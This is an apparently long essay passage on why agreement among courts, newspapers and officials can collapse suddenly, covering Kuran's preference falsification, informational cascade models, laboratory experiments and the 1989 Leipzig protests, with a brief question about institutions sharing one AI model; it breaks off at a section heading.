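# Hidden dissent and sudden collapse: whether agreement among human checks is easier to reverse than agreement among shared AI systems

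## Why checks that agree out of fear can stop agreeing suddenly

A check is a person or institution able to expose, block or refuse to carry out an abuse of power. Examples include a court that can annul an unlawful order, a newspaper that can publish the order and an official who can decline to carry it out. Countries set up several checks because any one may fail. Under an authoritarian ruler they can all fail at once, when courts still sit and newspapers still come out but nobody in either objects.

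Agreement of this kind can look permanent and then end within weeks. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, attributed both the calm and its rapid end to preference falsification, his term for misstating one's preferences in public because of social or political pressure. He used the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 as cases. In Russia and Iran, people the ruler depended on stopped cooperating. Soldiers in the Russian capital dispersed when the authorities called on them to control the crowds, and more and more Iranian government workers went on strike as the opposition to the Shah grew stronger.

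### Three checks and one climate of fear

Suppose a court, a newspaper and a civil servant each fail to stop an abuse in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail in the same case 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same fear silences all three in the same 10% of cases, they fail together 10% of the time, a hundred times as often, although each is individually as reliable as before. Adding a fourth check with the same failure rate would cut the chance of joint failure to 0.01% if failures were independent, but would leave it at 10% if the same fear silenced that check too. Checks that tend to fail in the same cases are correlated, so a second or third adds little protection.

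Partial correlation does nearly as much damage. If fear causes only half of each check's failures, it silences all three checks in 5% of cases, and in the other 95% each check fails independently about one time in nineteen. Each check still fails 10% of the time overall. All three fail together in just over 5% of cases, almost always because of fear.

These figures don't measure how long a joint failure lasts. Over a century, a 10% rate could mean forty lapses of three months, or one unbroken decade in which no court, newspaper or official resists. A country may recover from three months of unchecked rule with most of its institutions intact, but ten years is long enough for a ruler to rewrite the constitution and jail a generation of opponents. So it matters what ends a joint failure, as well as how often checks fail together.

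### Silence as a trade-off

Kuran puts political programmes on a line from 0, the government's, to 1, the opposition's. Each person has a private preference *x* somewhere on that line, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and each chooses a side to support in public. The choice brings two kinds of payoff. One is reputational: the rewards and punishments that come from being on a given side, which improve as that side grows. The other is integrity, the satisfaction of not misrepresenting oneself, and it shrinks as the public position moves away from *x*. A person sides openly with the opposition when

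F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here *S* is the share of people they expect to support the opposition openly, *F* is the reputational reward for doing so, *f* is the reward for supporting the government, and *N* is the value of integrity. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so many people switch at some level of *S*. This level is their threshold, the share of others who must already dissent openly before they will.

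Kuran leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of the inequality because one person's declaration hardly affects who rules, so even someone who badly wants change has little reason to go first. This is reasonable for a citizen in a crowd but fits a judge less well. Kuran gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, but he assumes that even the largest weight is very small. On a court of nine, one vote can decide the case, and a judge who knows this has a motive to speak that the model omits.

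Kuran's theory differs from economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution by including the integrity term. In Tullock's theory, people join whichever side benefits them more, whatever they privately think. Both theories can explain why some Iranians deserted the Shah as his defeat became likely. Tullock's does not easily explain why others stayed loyal at great risk to themselves, some of them even after he had fallen. Still, Tullock's point matters for officials and judges, who may abandon a failing government without ever having objected to it.

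People decide whether to join the opposition openly based on the share of others they expect to join, and their decisions produce the actual share. Open opposition settles only where the expected and actual shares match. In one of Kuran's hypothetical societies, even if everyone expected 70% to support the opposition, only 20% would join. Expectations would then drop, and open opposition would fall to zero. No rumour or demonstration, however dramatic, could start a revolution there. In another, open opposition is also zero, but private opinion has moved towards the opposition and the rewards for joining it have improved. If people there came to expect that a little over 20% would support it, open support would grow until it was unanimous.

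Growing discontent is not enough by itself to start a revolt. Kuran describes a case in which a fifth of the population fully shares the opposition's aims, yet nobody speaks out because the penalty for being early is too high. He cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. In both France and Iran, he argues, the trigger was largely a relaxation of repression. The Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals, to pre-empt pressure from US President Jimmy Carter over human rights. People used these freedoms to criticise the Shah, and others saw how many critics there were.

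Relaxing repression has little effect, though, when few people privately want change. In one of Kuran's examples, the relative penalty for dissent falls steeply, and open opposition rises from zero to 5% and stays there.

### A society of ten people

After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Kuran applied the theory to them in *Now out of Never* (1991). There he reduced the argument to a list of thresholds for a society of ten people:

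0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 dissents whatever anyone else does, which puts open opposition at 10%. Everyone else needs to see at least 20% before joining, so that person can remain the only dissenter for years.

Now suppose the second person has a bad experience, perhaps an insult from an official, that lowers their threshold from 20 to 10. One dissenter in ten is now enough for them to join, which raises open opposition to 20%. That meets the third person's threshold, and their joining raises opposition to 30%. The fourth person then joins and raises it to 40%, and the process continues until it reaches 90%, with only the unconditional loyalist left. This is a preference cascade, a chain in which each person's open dissent brings the next person to their threshold. Eight people changed sides, although only the second person's threshold had changed.

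Small differences in the list can have large effects. If the third person had needed 30% instead of 20%, open opposition would have stopped at 20% after the second person defected.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | Open opposition comes to rest at |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |

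The original ten people could also have reached 90% with no change in anyone's threshold. If someone had persuaded the second person to join the first, the two would have made up 20%, and others would have followed until 90% had joined. Organisation can therefore have the same effect as an accident. According to Shelli Gimelstein's 2013 summary of the article, reproduced in *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991*, Kuran argues that a slightly larger or better organised group may succeed where a small one fails.

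A ruler could not restore the old silence by undoing the insult. Suppose that after the collapse the second person's threshold goes back up to 20. With 90% in open opposition, the threshold is still met, so that person stays in opposition.

### Why nobody sees it coming

Before the second person's bad day, an observer would have seen one dissenter and nine supporters both in this society and in the one that stalls at 20%. A secret ballot might not have told them apart either, since it would count how many people dislike the government but not show how much company each of them needs before saying so. Kuran proposed a measure of the danger called revolutionary potential. It is the rise in open opposition from its present level to its level after a collapse, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to set the collapse off. On a scale from 0 to 1, his hypothetical societies score from 0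 to 0.85, and several with very different scores have no open opposition.

When rulers frighten people into silence, they make it harder for themselves to learn what those people think. Dissidents can't easily judge the mood of the whole country either, because they know only their own minds and perhaps those of a few friends. Governments that did collect private opinions could keep the results from everyone else. *Now out of Never*, by Kuran, cites an official Czechoslovak bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

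Revolutions have surprised their own leaders as well as foreign observers. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed, and as late as that December his aides were looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the Tsar's dynasty fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders, "but nothing serious".

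These failures fit the theory but do not establish it. Observers might miss a revolution because private opinion was hidden, because it changed very quickly, or because they were not paying attention. Kuran does have some direct evidence of concealment. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, and many later said that they had resented it. But Kuran himself points out that accounts given after a revolution are suspect on his theory, since people then have a reason to claim that they had always opposed the old regime. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), which generalises his model to several countries, acknowledges that models built on preferences and identity are hard to validate with real data. Kuran has argued that a theory that forecasts when revolutions will happen would refute his claim that they are unpredictable.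 That would test whether people can foresee a collapse, but testing whether hidden views cause it requires measurements of private opinion taken beforehand.

This can happen outside dictatorships too. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk gave Kuran the example of American newspapers that had dismissed the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. *New York* magazine then published a long article taking the idea seriously, and within weeks most of the others treated it as respectable. Mounk thought journalists had been holding back until someone else went first. That may be right, but evidence for the idea had been accumulating in the meantime, and editors who simply changed their minds would have behaved in much the same way. Kuran replied that journalists can sometimes sense such a shift early from private conversations, for instance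 at dinner parties, and that some see a chance to make a reputation by starting the cascade.

### What a collapse needs

Agreement can collapse suddenly only when people hide a contrary view, differ in how much support they need before voicing it, can see others dissent, and have the power to act on their view. An essay on the #MeToo movement republished by Brewminate lists three conditions for movements that seem to come from nowhere, including preference falsification and differing thresholds. It adds that victims of harassment had concealed experiences as well as opinions, and that one woman made her accusation only after learning that she was not alone. In a check whose job is to expose abuses, what people hide may well be a fact, such as the contents of a document or something a clerk saw.

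The cascade releases dissent that people had been hiding. If nine of the ten people sincerely supported the government, making dissent safer would reveal nine supporters.

The chain is possible because people have different thresholds. If ten people all detest the government but each needs to see two others act first, none of them will act. A few very brave people won't start a chain unless someone slightly less brave is ready to follow them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical study of how people adjust to punishment, reports a similar preliminary result: when people merely drift towards one another's opinions or boldness, a small minority of bold dissidents is not enough to drive a larger cascade. It also finds that boldness matters a great deal while an authority is still moderate and tightening step by step, since persistent early dissent may deter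 it from harsher policies.

No one can respond to dissent they do not know about. Kuran told Mounk that dozens of people had set themselves on fire in Tunisia before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi did. Bouazizi's act was filmed, the footage spread widely, and the protests that followed toppled the government. *The Arab Spring* (2012) models this by assuming that a protest movement grows only once it is large enough for the general population to notice. Because the model assumes this threshold, it cannot prove that visibility was decisive, but the assumption is plausible, and censors evidently share it. Among checks, a judge's objection in a closed hearing does not make the next judge more willing to object, and an article that an editor quietly drops does not embolden other journalists.

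Whether the change is sudden may also depend on how people are connected. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) presents a model based on the Tunisian uprising in which one person's rebellion can tip a whole society into revolt when rebels form new, lasting ties with one another. When ties are fixed or short-lived, the number of rebels rises gradually after crossing the same threshold. If that carries over to institutions, judges and officials who cannot find new allies might join the dissent slowly, one office at a time.

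Checks that turn against a government also need the power to stop it. In Kuran's model, political power follows declared support almost automatically. The government makes concessions as the opposition's weighted share grows, and it loses control once that share passes one half. Real governments can ignore a majority as long as armed men obey them, which is why it matters that the model weights some people's support more heavily than others'. Khomeini urged his followers to win over the soldiers in the Shah's 700,000-man army rather than fight them, and the factions working against the Tsar likewise put more effort into winning over troops than into arming the crowds. Similarly, a court that has lost jurisdiction over a case may be unable to stop the government even if its judges denounce it unanimously.

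### Where the agreement comes from

The argument so far assumes that the checks agree out of fear. Agreement with another source looks much the same from outside, but ending it can require something very different.

Checks may also agree because people draw conclusions from what others do. An official who sees ten colleagues approve a policy may conclude that they know something, and set aside their own contrary evidence. Economists call a run of such copying an informational cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of that research, also covers Kuran's models, but notes that in them the pressure to conform directly affects people's payoffs. Other models, such as the one Susanne Lohmann applied to the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989, give a larger role to what people learn from watching others. People who copy because of what they infer are not acting out of fear,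 but they still have their own evidence and may return to it if they discover how little the others knew.

A ruler can also select loyalists. Once the government has replaced every independent judge with a believer, the court's agreement is sincere, and a free press or a large demonstration will not bring out hidden objections because there are none. Kuran's account of what follows revolutions suggests why rulers do this. New regimes in France, Russia and Iran killed or imprisoned many of their own supporters, which he attributes to the leaders' fear that some of them were pretending. The leaders had just seen one government suddenly lose its support, so they had reason to distrust their own. A purge has drawbacks, but it removes people who might later defect and leaves less hidden dissent in a court or an army.

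Finally, checks may agree because their judgements have a common origin. Suppose three courts all rely on one forensic laboratory whose method is faulty. All three convict the same innocent people, though the judges are not afraid, have not copied one another and owe nobody any loyalty. They have never had grounds to doubt the results, so they will go on convicting until someone brings in evidence from another source. Agreement out of fear can become this kind of agreement if, as Kuran has argued elsewhere, people who hear only the approved opinion gradually stop having any other.

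Reversible correlation is agreement that can end without replacing or retraining those who agree, because they already have contrary views or evidence that they aren't acting on. Fear leaves people with a contrary view they don't express, and inference leaves them with evidence they don't use. Selection leaves little or nothing of either kind, and so does a common origin if it has shaped everything the checks know about the matter. Most real institutions contain a mix of people who believe, people who are afraid and people who copy others, and the proportions are hard to estimate from what they do in public. Reversible agreement can also last a long time. Kuran's ten people could have stayed at 10% indefinitely, and nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that what replaces the old agreement will be freer. In Iran, many of those who had marched against the Shah soon had to hide their opinions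 again, though the opinions were different ones.

If courts, newspapers and ministries relied on the same AI model, their judgments would have an unusually exact common origin, because every copy of a model has identical weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Would those copies have any hidden dissent that a change of circumstances could bring out, or would they keep agreeing until someone retrained or replaced them?

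## Informational cascades: following others against one's own evidence

Courts and newspapers can also agree on a wrong answer when nobody in them is afraid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and independent work by the economist Abhijit Banerjee showed that people who care only about being right may ignore their own evidence and copy one another. In both models, people decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

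### Two choices are enough

Suppose either A or B is the right answer, and both are equally likely at the start. Each person receives a private signal that points to the right answer two times in three, independently of the other people's signals. Nobody gains anything by agreeing with the others.

The first person follows their own signal, so if they choose A, the second person knows that signal was A. If the second person's signal is also A, they choose A too. If it is B, the two signals cancel out, and we assume the second person follows their own. So if both people choose A, both had A signals.

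If the third person receives a B signal, they still choose A. Two A signals are four times as likely if A is right (4/9) as if B is right (1/9), while one B signal is only twice as likely if B is right. Together they give odds of 2 to 1 for A, a probability of 2/3. The third person would also have chosen A with an A signal, so the fourth person can't infer the third's signal from that choice and has only the first two choices and their own signal to go on. The fourth therefore chooses A regardless of their own signal, and so does everyone after that, so ten thousand people can end up agreeing on the basis of two signals.

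The chance that the first two signals both mislead is 1/9. If they disagree, the third person is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. Counting these restarts, the sequence settles on the wrong answer one time in five. Someone deciding alone would be wrong one time in three, so copying is sensible for each individual. But if 101 people could see all of one another's signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. In the version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. That raises the chance of settling on the wrong answer to 2/7, because the second person to choose A may have done so only because of the coin.

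If courts copied earlier rulings in this way, all the courts that ruled after the copying began would be right or wrong together. Adding more courts would protect people no better than it does when the same fear keeps every court silent.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes Banerjee's model, in which people pick a number between 0 and 1 and are rewarded only for an exact hit. Some people have no signal, and the rest have one that is either exactly right or pure noise. Because a near miss is not rewarded, nobody gains by compromising between their own number and someone else's, and people may all settle on the same wrong one. The paper also explains that when choices can vary finely and near misses do count, small differences in evidence usually show up in people's choices, so later people can keep learning from them. By that reasoning, a judge who sets damages reveals more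 of their doubts than one who can only uphold or annul an order.

### Why one disclosure can overturn a long run

Ten thousand choices of A provide no more evidence than the first two. Suppose a public inquiry that is right nine times in ten reports that the answer is B. The early choices made A four times as likely as B, and the report favours B by nine to one, so the next person puts A at 31% before looking at their own signal. An A signal raises that only to 47%, so they choose B, and so does everyone after them.

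A disclosure no better than a single private signal will not reverse the run at once, but it makes people with B signals start acting on them again, so a reversal becomes possible. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect on accuracy when private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public disclosures, there is an 81% probability that the group has settled on the right answer by the thousandth person. An average of one disclosure per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

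Even the possibility that circumstances have changed can break a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives an example in which there is a 5% chance that the right answer switches after the hundredth person. The next person goes back to following their own signal, and the group reverses its choice a little over 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

The effect of a public statement also depends on when it comes out. In the example with two-in-three signals, a statement that is right 70% of the time would loosen an established cascade. But if it came out before anyone had chosen, it would outweigh any single private signal, so everyone would follow it and they would all be wrong 30% of the time. Without the statement, they would have settled on the wrong answer only 20% of the time.

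### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns holding different mixes of coloured balls. One urn was chosen at random, and six participants in turn privately saw one draw from it, then announced which urn they thought it was. They earned money for a correct guess, and each draw indicated the right urn two times in three. Of 45 such sequences, 64% contained a cascade that lasted to the end and 27% contained one that broke. Participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

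Sequences of six people are too short to show whether cascades last. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran the game with 20 or 40 people in each sequence. Participants were students at Caltech and UCLA, who earned a dollar for a right guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Their signals were right either five or six times in nine. The theory predicts that nearly every sequence will contain one cascade that never breaks. An unbroken cascade appeared in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40.

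The breaks tended to move groups toward the right answer. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one to form was on the right answer more than 21% of the time, whereas fewer than 6% of broken right cascades gave way to a wrong one. Goeree and colleagues attribute this to people making mistakes, but fewer when they stand to lose more. Someone whose signal agrees with the cascade has two reasons not to break it, so most people who break one have a signal that contradicts it, as 84% did in the experiment. Later participants can therefore learn something from a lone dissenter, and most of those who chose immediately after a break followed their own signals.

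This is only partly reassuring, because cascades can last when private evidence is good. In a single extra session with signals that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 cascades among 20 people never broke. When people have better private evidence, they can be more confident that the first few choices were sound, so they test them less often. Cascades based on good evidence are also more likely to be right, but when one is wrong, the group may have to wait for outside information to correct it.

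People also give their own signals more weight than they should in theory. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Anyone trying to maximise their earnings would switch as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1. Weizsäcker calculated that when following others paid better, participants earned 53% of what was possible, little more than they would have by guessing.

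Weizsäcker's result overstates the bias, because it relied on signal accuracy estimated from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) used the true figures on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions. People followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what the best choice would have paid. They switched to following others once the chance that their own signal was wrong reached about 61%, or odds of roughly 1.6 to 1.

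Part of the remaining reluctance probably reflects low stakes rather than distrust. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) points out that people usually gain little money by going against their own signal, so they have less reason to get that decision right. But Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people did worse when others' choices contradicted their signal, even after allowing for the stakes. Whatever the cause, a modest bias towards one's own evidence helps everyone who decides later, because it reveals more of that evidence to them.

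*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger groups do better. Participants guessed repeatedly over 20 rounds, with a fresh draw each round. When they saw one another's guesses but not one another's draws, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When they saw the draws as well, the larger groups did better. This suggests that courts or newspapers may gain more from sharing evidence than from adding members who see only one another's conclusions.

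Imitation could also help, however. Among groups that could already see every draw, those that also saw one another's guesses were right more often, and they relied on those guesses mainly when the draws were close to even. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people benefited from others' work in adding up the evidence. People who copied for that reason weren't withholding evidence from the group, because everyone could already see the draws.

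### Unused evidence and unspoken wishes

A frightened supporter of change in Kuran's theory claims not to want it, whereas the third person in the cascade example sincerely thinks A is probably right. That person would vote for A even in a secret ballot, so an anonymous poll could find unanimous agreement even if most people had received B signals. To uncover the contrary evidence, a pollster would have to ask each person what their own signal had shown before they learned the others' choices.

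Promising safety to dissenters would not change the behavior of a group in an informational cascade, since nobody in it is holding back out of fear. Publishing the members' private signals would end the agreement if most of those signals contradicted it. Frightened judges, by contrast, may already know that an order is unlawful, and more proof doesn't reduce the penalty for objecting. A revelation can still lead them to object if everyone sees it and each judge expects the others to react, but in that case it works by making dissent look safer.

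Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that sanctions make conformity harder to break as more people join, while a cascade is as fragile after a million followers as after one. They noted that small shocks can also have large effects in Kuran's model, but only for particular values, as in his ten-person example, where one threshold changes. In their own model, a group always settles near a tipping point because people start copying as soon as the choices they have seen outweigh a single private signal. This is a good reason to expect agreement based on copying to be easier to reverse than agreement based on fear, provided that new evidence arrives and people believe it.

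### When agreeing also pays

An official may learn from colleagues and also want their approval. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) adds a reward for approval to the cascade model. Each person gets 1 for endorsing the true account of an event, plus an amount *v* for endorsing one particular account, L, whether or not it is true. Everyone knows *v*. A person then endorses the rival account, H, only if they think it at least (1 + *v*)/2 likely to be true, which is 62.5% when *v* is 1/4. One of the cases that prompted the model is the Dreyfus affair, in which one French court convicted an innocent officer of treason and another acquitted the real spy, to public applause.

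The reward makes people more willing to endorse L, and observers who know this read less into each endorsement. In the basic case, no private signal favours either account by more than 3 to 1, and public belief reaches the point where copying starts without overshooting it. Raising *v* from 0 to 1/4 then doubles the chance of a consensus on L when L is false, from 1/4 to 1/2, and a consensus on L is right 64% of the time instead of 75%. Observers in this model discount endorsements correctly, but they can't recover evidence that people have stopped acting on.

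In this mixed case, removing the reward can bring out private evidence without any new disclosure. Once everyone endorses L, H has a 36% chance of being true given the public record. Someone with the strongest private evidence for H would put that chance at 62.5%, exactly the level at which the reward makes them indifferent between endorsing H and L. Without the reward, that person would prefer to endorse H, and others would learn from the endorsement.

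A larger reward can also make a false consensus on L slightly less likely. Gradwohl and colleagues constructed an example in which people's private evidence is either moderately or very accurate. At the lower reward, one endorsement of L is convincing enough to start a cascade. At a higher reward, even people with moderate evidence for H endorse L, so a first endorsement is weak evidence and the next person still considers their own. The chance of a false consensus on L falls from 16.3% to 15.6%. This improvement depends on how the evidence is distributed, and a much larger reward makes a false consensus more likely again.

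The model leaves out coercion. A fixed, publicly known penalty for endorsing H would have the same effect as an equal reward for endorsing L, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. In Kuran's account, by contrast, penalties shrink as more people dissent.

### A judge and an editor

Suppose a judge's reading of the file suggests that a detention order is unlawful, but two other courts have upheld similar orders. The other judges presumably had their reasons, so this one upholds the order too, and a fourth judge now sees three rulings upholding such orders. If the earlier courts had published their reasoning, the third judge could have checked whether the first two had seen the same weakness, or whether the second had merely deferred to the first, which the rulings alone do not show. Judges also defer because precedent requires them to follow a higher court, whatever they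 infer from its ruling.

The order in which judges speak matters too. If the first is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second has reason to defer at once, and all the judges end up following one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, judges on the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* cites a similar practice in present-day US Navy courts.

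An editor with a promising source may still drop a story after hearing that two rival newspapers looked into it and dropped it. If the rivals' reasons turn out to have been weak, the editor can go back to the source. But reporting costs money, and people are more inclined to copy others when they must pay for their own evidence. An editor who didn't send a reporter because the rivals had dropped the story has no notes to go back to, so the reporting will have to start from the beginning.

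## East Germany, 1989

East Germany's communist government lost control of the streets of Leipzig in October 1989 and of its border a month later. Kuran traces the collapse to opposition that people had hidden, while the political scientist Susanne Lohmann traces it to knowledge they had not shared about how bad the government was.

### Thirty-six quiet years

About 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt in June 1953, and Soviet tanks helped the government put it down. Officials announced 25 deaths, but *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) cites archives suggesting that hundreds may have died. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) describes mass demonstrations as unheard of from then until 1989. In June 1989 the leadership publicly backed the Chinese government's violent suppression of its democracy movement, so anyone thinking of marching that autumn had reason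 to fear a violent response.

The protests grew out of Monday evening peace prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig. According to Dale's *Of 'Raisins' and 'Yeast'*, pastors and opposition activists had kept these services going through the 1980s despite pressure from church authorities, and in early 1989 people who had applied to emigrate began turning them into protests. That May, activists found that the government had falsified the results of local elections.

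Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the crowd at the church on 4 September at about 1,200. Officers of the Stasi, the secret police, tore banners out of people's hands. Lohmann dates the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations to 25 September. On 2 October, a crowd of as many as 20,000 pushed through a police cordon and met a second line of police with shields, batons and dogs, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*. On Saturday 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, more than 4,000 people turned out in Leipzig, and police used a water cannon on them.

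### The night of 9 October

On 6 October the party's newspaper in the city, the *Leipziger Volkszeitung*, printed a letter from a unit of the workers' militia, a paramilitary force of factory employees. The unit wanted to stop the "counter-revolutionary" protests, with weapons in hand if necessary. *9 October in Leipzig* reports that the letter had been commissioned. Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989* reports that by Monday people had heard that hospitals were clearing wards and preparing extra blood.

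The authorities' plans, which Hertle reconstructs in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, were nearly as alarming as the rumours. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had told regional party secretaries to stop any further riots from the outset. The Stasi minister ordered his officers to carry their guns at all times. About 8,000 police, Stasi, militia and soldiers were to keep a crowd from forming, helped by 5,000 party members and state employees whose job was to argue with people. If a march set off anyway, the forces were to split it, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders.

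That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur, three local party secretaries, a church official and a writer drafted an appeal for calm that promised dialogue, and Leipzig radio broadcast it. By joining the appeal, the secretaries became the only officials to depart publicly from the party line that night. German History in Documents and Images credits the appeal with helping to keep the evening peaceful, but not with deciding the outcome.

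The police had planned for up to 50,000 people, and many more came. State television sent a live feed from Leipzig to the interior ministry, where commanders watched without sound and saw no way of pushing the crowd off the ring road. At 6.35 pm the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister to agree that his forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the regional party, then ordered them to do nothing unless the marchers attacked. Hackenberg had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, but the marchers had passed the station by the time Krenz rang back.

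Accounts differ on who called off the operation to stop the march. According to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Hackenberg did so on his own authority because Honecker could not be reached. Krenz's supporters later credited him, but that claim was already disputed when the Los Angeles Times (1989) covered it that December. Hertle's evidence indicates that Krenz called back too late to affect the decision. In every account, the local officials had orders to stop the march, which none of them had refused beforehand, and they abandoned those orders once the crowd was too big.

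### From the ring road to the Wall

West German television carried the news, and protests spread across East Germany. The party replaced Honecker with Krenz on 18 October. Turnout in Leipzig peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, two days after an even larger demonstration in East Berlin.

On the evening of 9 November, Politburo member Günter Schabowski told a televised press conference that new rules allowing travel to the West applied immediately, which the leadership had not intended. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin. At Bornholmer Straße the officers on duty asked for instructions and got none that would clear the street. They first let out some of the loudest people, hoping to relieve the pressure, and at about 11.30 pm Harald Jäger, the senior passport officer there, had the barrier opened for everyone. As in Leipzig, a man ordered to hold back a crowd faced far more people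 than anyone had planned for and got no help from his superiors.

The press and the courts mostly followed events rather than leading them. The *Leipziger Volkszeitung* had printed the militia's threat, and East Germans who wanted to see the marches had to watch Western channels. People facing prosecution over the demonstrations got relief from the Council of State, the collective head of state, rather than from the courts. The council, by then chaired by Krenz, declared an amnesty on 27 October. No court convicted a former East German leader of vote fraud until 1993, after unification, and that court imposed no punishment.

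### Who had doubts before October

If officials were hiding dissent, some evidence of it should date from before they knew how things would turn out, and a little does. On 21 November 1988, the director of the state's Central Institute for Youth Research warned of a deep change in young people's attitudes and complained that people who reported to the top still made things look better than they were. He added that the change might be even stronger among adults, but the institute did not know. The text appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung*. His institute had been polling young people anonymously, in writing and in groups, usually with samples of more than 1,000. Lohmann notes that these samples weren't representative by Western standards, but the polls did measure private opinion under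 the old government.

The best evidence about the men with guns comes from 9 October itself, when the authorities called up the Leipzig militia. One battalion arrived at full strength, but five companies mustered only 40% to 58% of their members. Hertle writes that half the men had stayed at home or changed sides. The roll-call is hard to dismiss as hindsight, because the men chose before anyone knew whether there would be shooting. But it doesn't show their reasons. Some may have opposed the government, while others may have been loyal but unwilling to shoot their neighbours, or afraid of being hurt.

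A report on morale in the Leipzig police, dated 10 October, recorded a prevailing view in the ranks that police methods could no longer deal with the protests. This is weaker evidence of hidden dissent than it looks, because the officers were judging whether the methods worked, and they had reached that judgement, or at least felt free to voice it, after watching their own side back down.

Later statements deserve more suspicion. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, quotes a member of the Stasi as saying that its officers had been more afraid of the people than the people had reason to be of them. This may be true, but by then former officers had good reason to describe themselves as frightened. The evidence for what Jäger thought before he opened the barrier also comes mostly from interviews he gave afterwards.

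### What a crowd reveals

In Lohmann's model, each person has had some experience of the government, good or bad, that others can't see. People also differ in how much they want the government gone. Each person weighs what they know and want against the risk of marching. Everyone then sees how many marched, revises their opinion of the government, and decides whether to march next time and whether to keep supporting the government. The government falls if it loses enough support.

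Committed opponents march whatever their recent experience, so others learn nothing new from their turnout. Moderates march only after a bad experience, so their turnout does give others new information. In an invented example, a city has 50,000 moderates. If the government is tolerable, 10% of them have had an experience bad enough to make them march, and if it is malign, 40% have. A crowd of a given size is then stronger or weaker evidence of a malign government depending on how many committed opponents the city has.

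| Committed opponents in the city | Turnout if the government is tolerable | Turnout if it is malign |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 20,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 |

People have to compare the size of a march with what they expected. A march of 25,000 is damning for the regime if people expected fewer, and reassuring if they expected more. Even a small march can shift opinion if it is larger than expected, and a huge one can end a movement if it is smaller than expected.

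The change in who was marching in Leipzig fits this account. Early in the year, most of the protesters wanted to leave the country, and everyone else could learn little from seeing them march, since they had already rejected it. By autumn, others were answering the slogan "We want out" with "We're staying here". Marching was a bigger step for people who meant to go on living and working under the government.

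Lohmann applies the model to 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, which she groups into five cycles. She argues that the demonstrations revealed hidden information about the government until it could no longer survive, then faded slowly because they had less left to reveal. The rise and decline fit her account, but the decline has a simpler explanation. Once the border was open and free elections were on the way, people had less to march for.

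Testing the claim about expectations requires knowing what people expected each week. Lohmann used participants' diaries to find out how risky they thought marching was. The police forecast of 50,000 marchers for 9 October is a rare record of expected turnout, and the surprise at the actual turnout fits the model well. But the people surprised were those responsible for stopping the march. They learned that they could not stop it, and they could have learned this without changing their opinion of the government.

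### Counting the marchers

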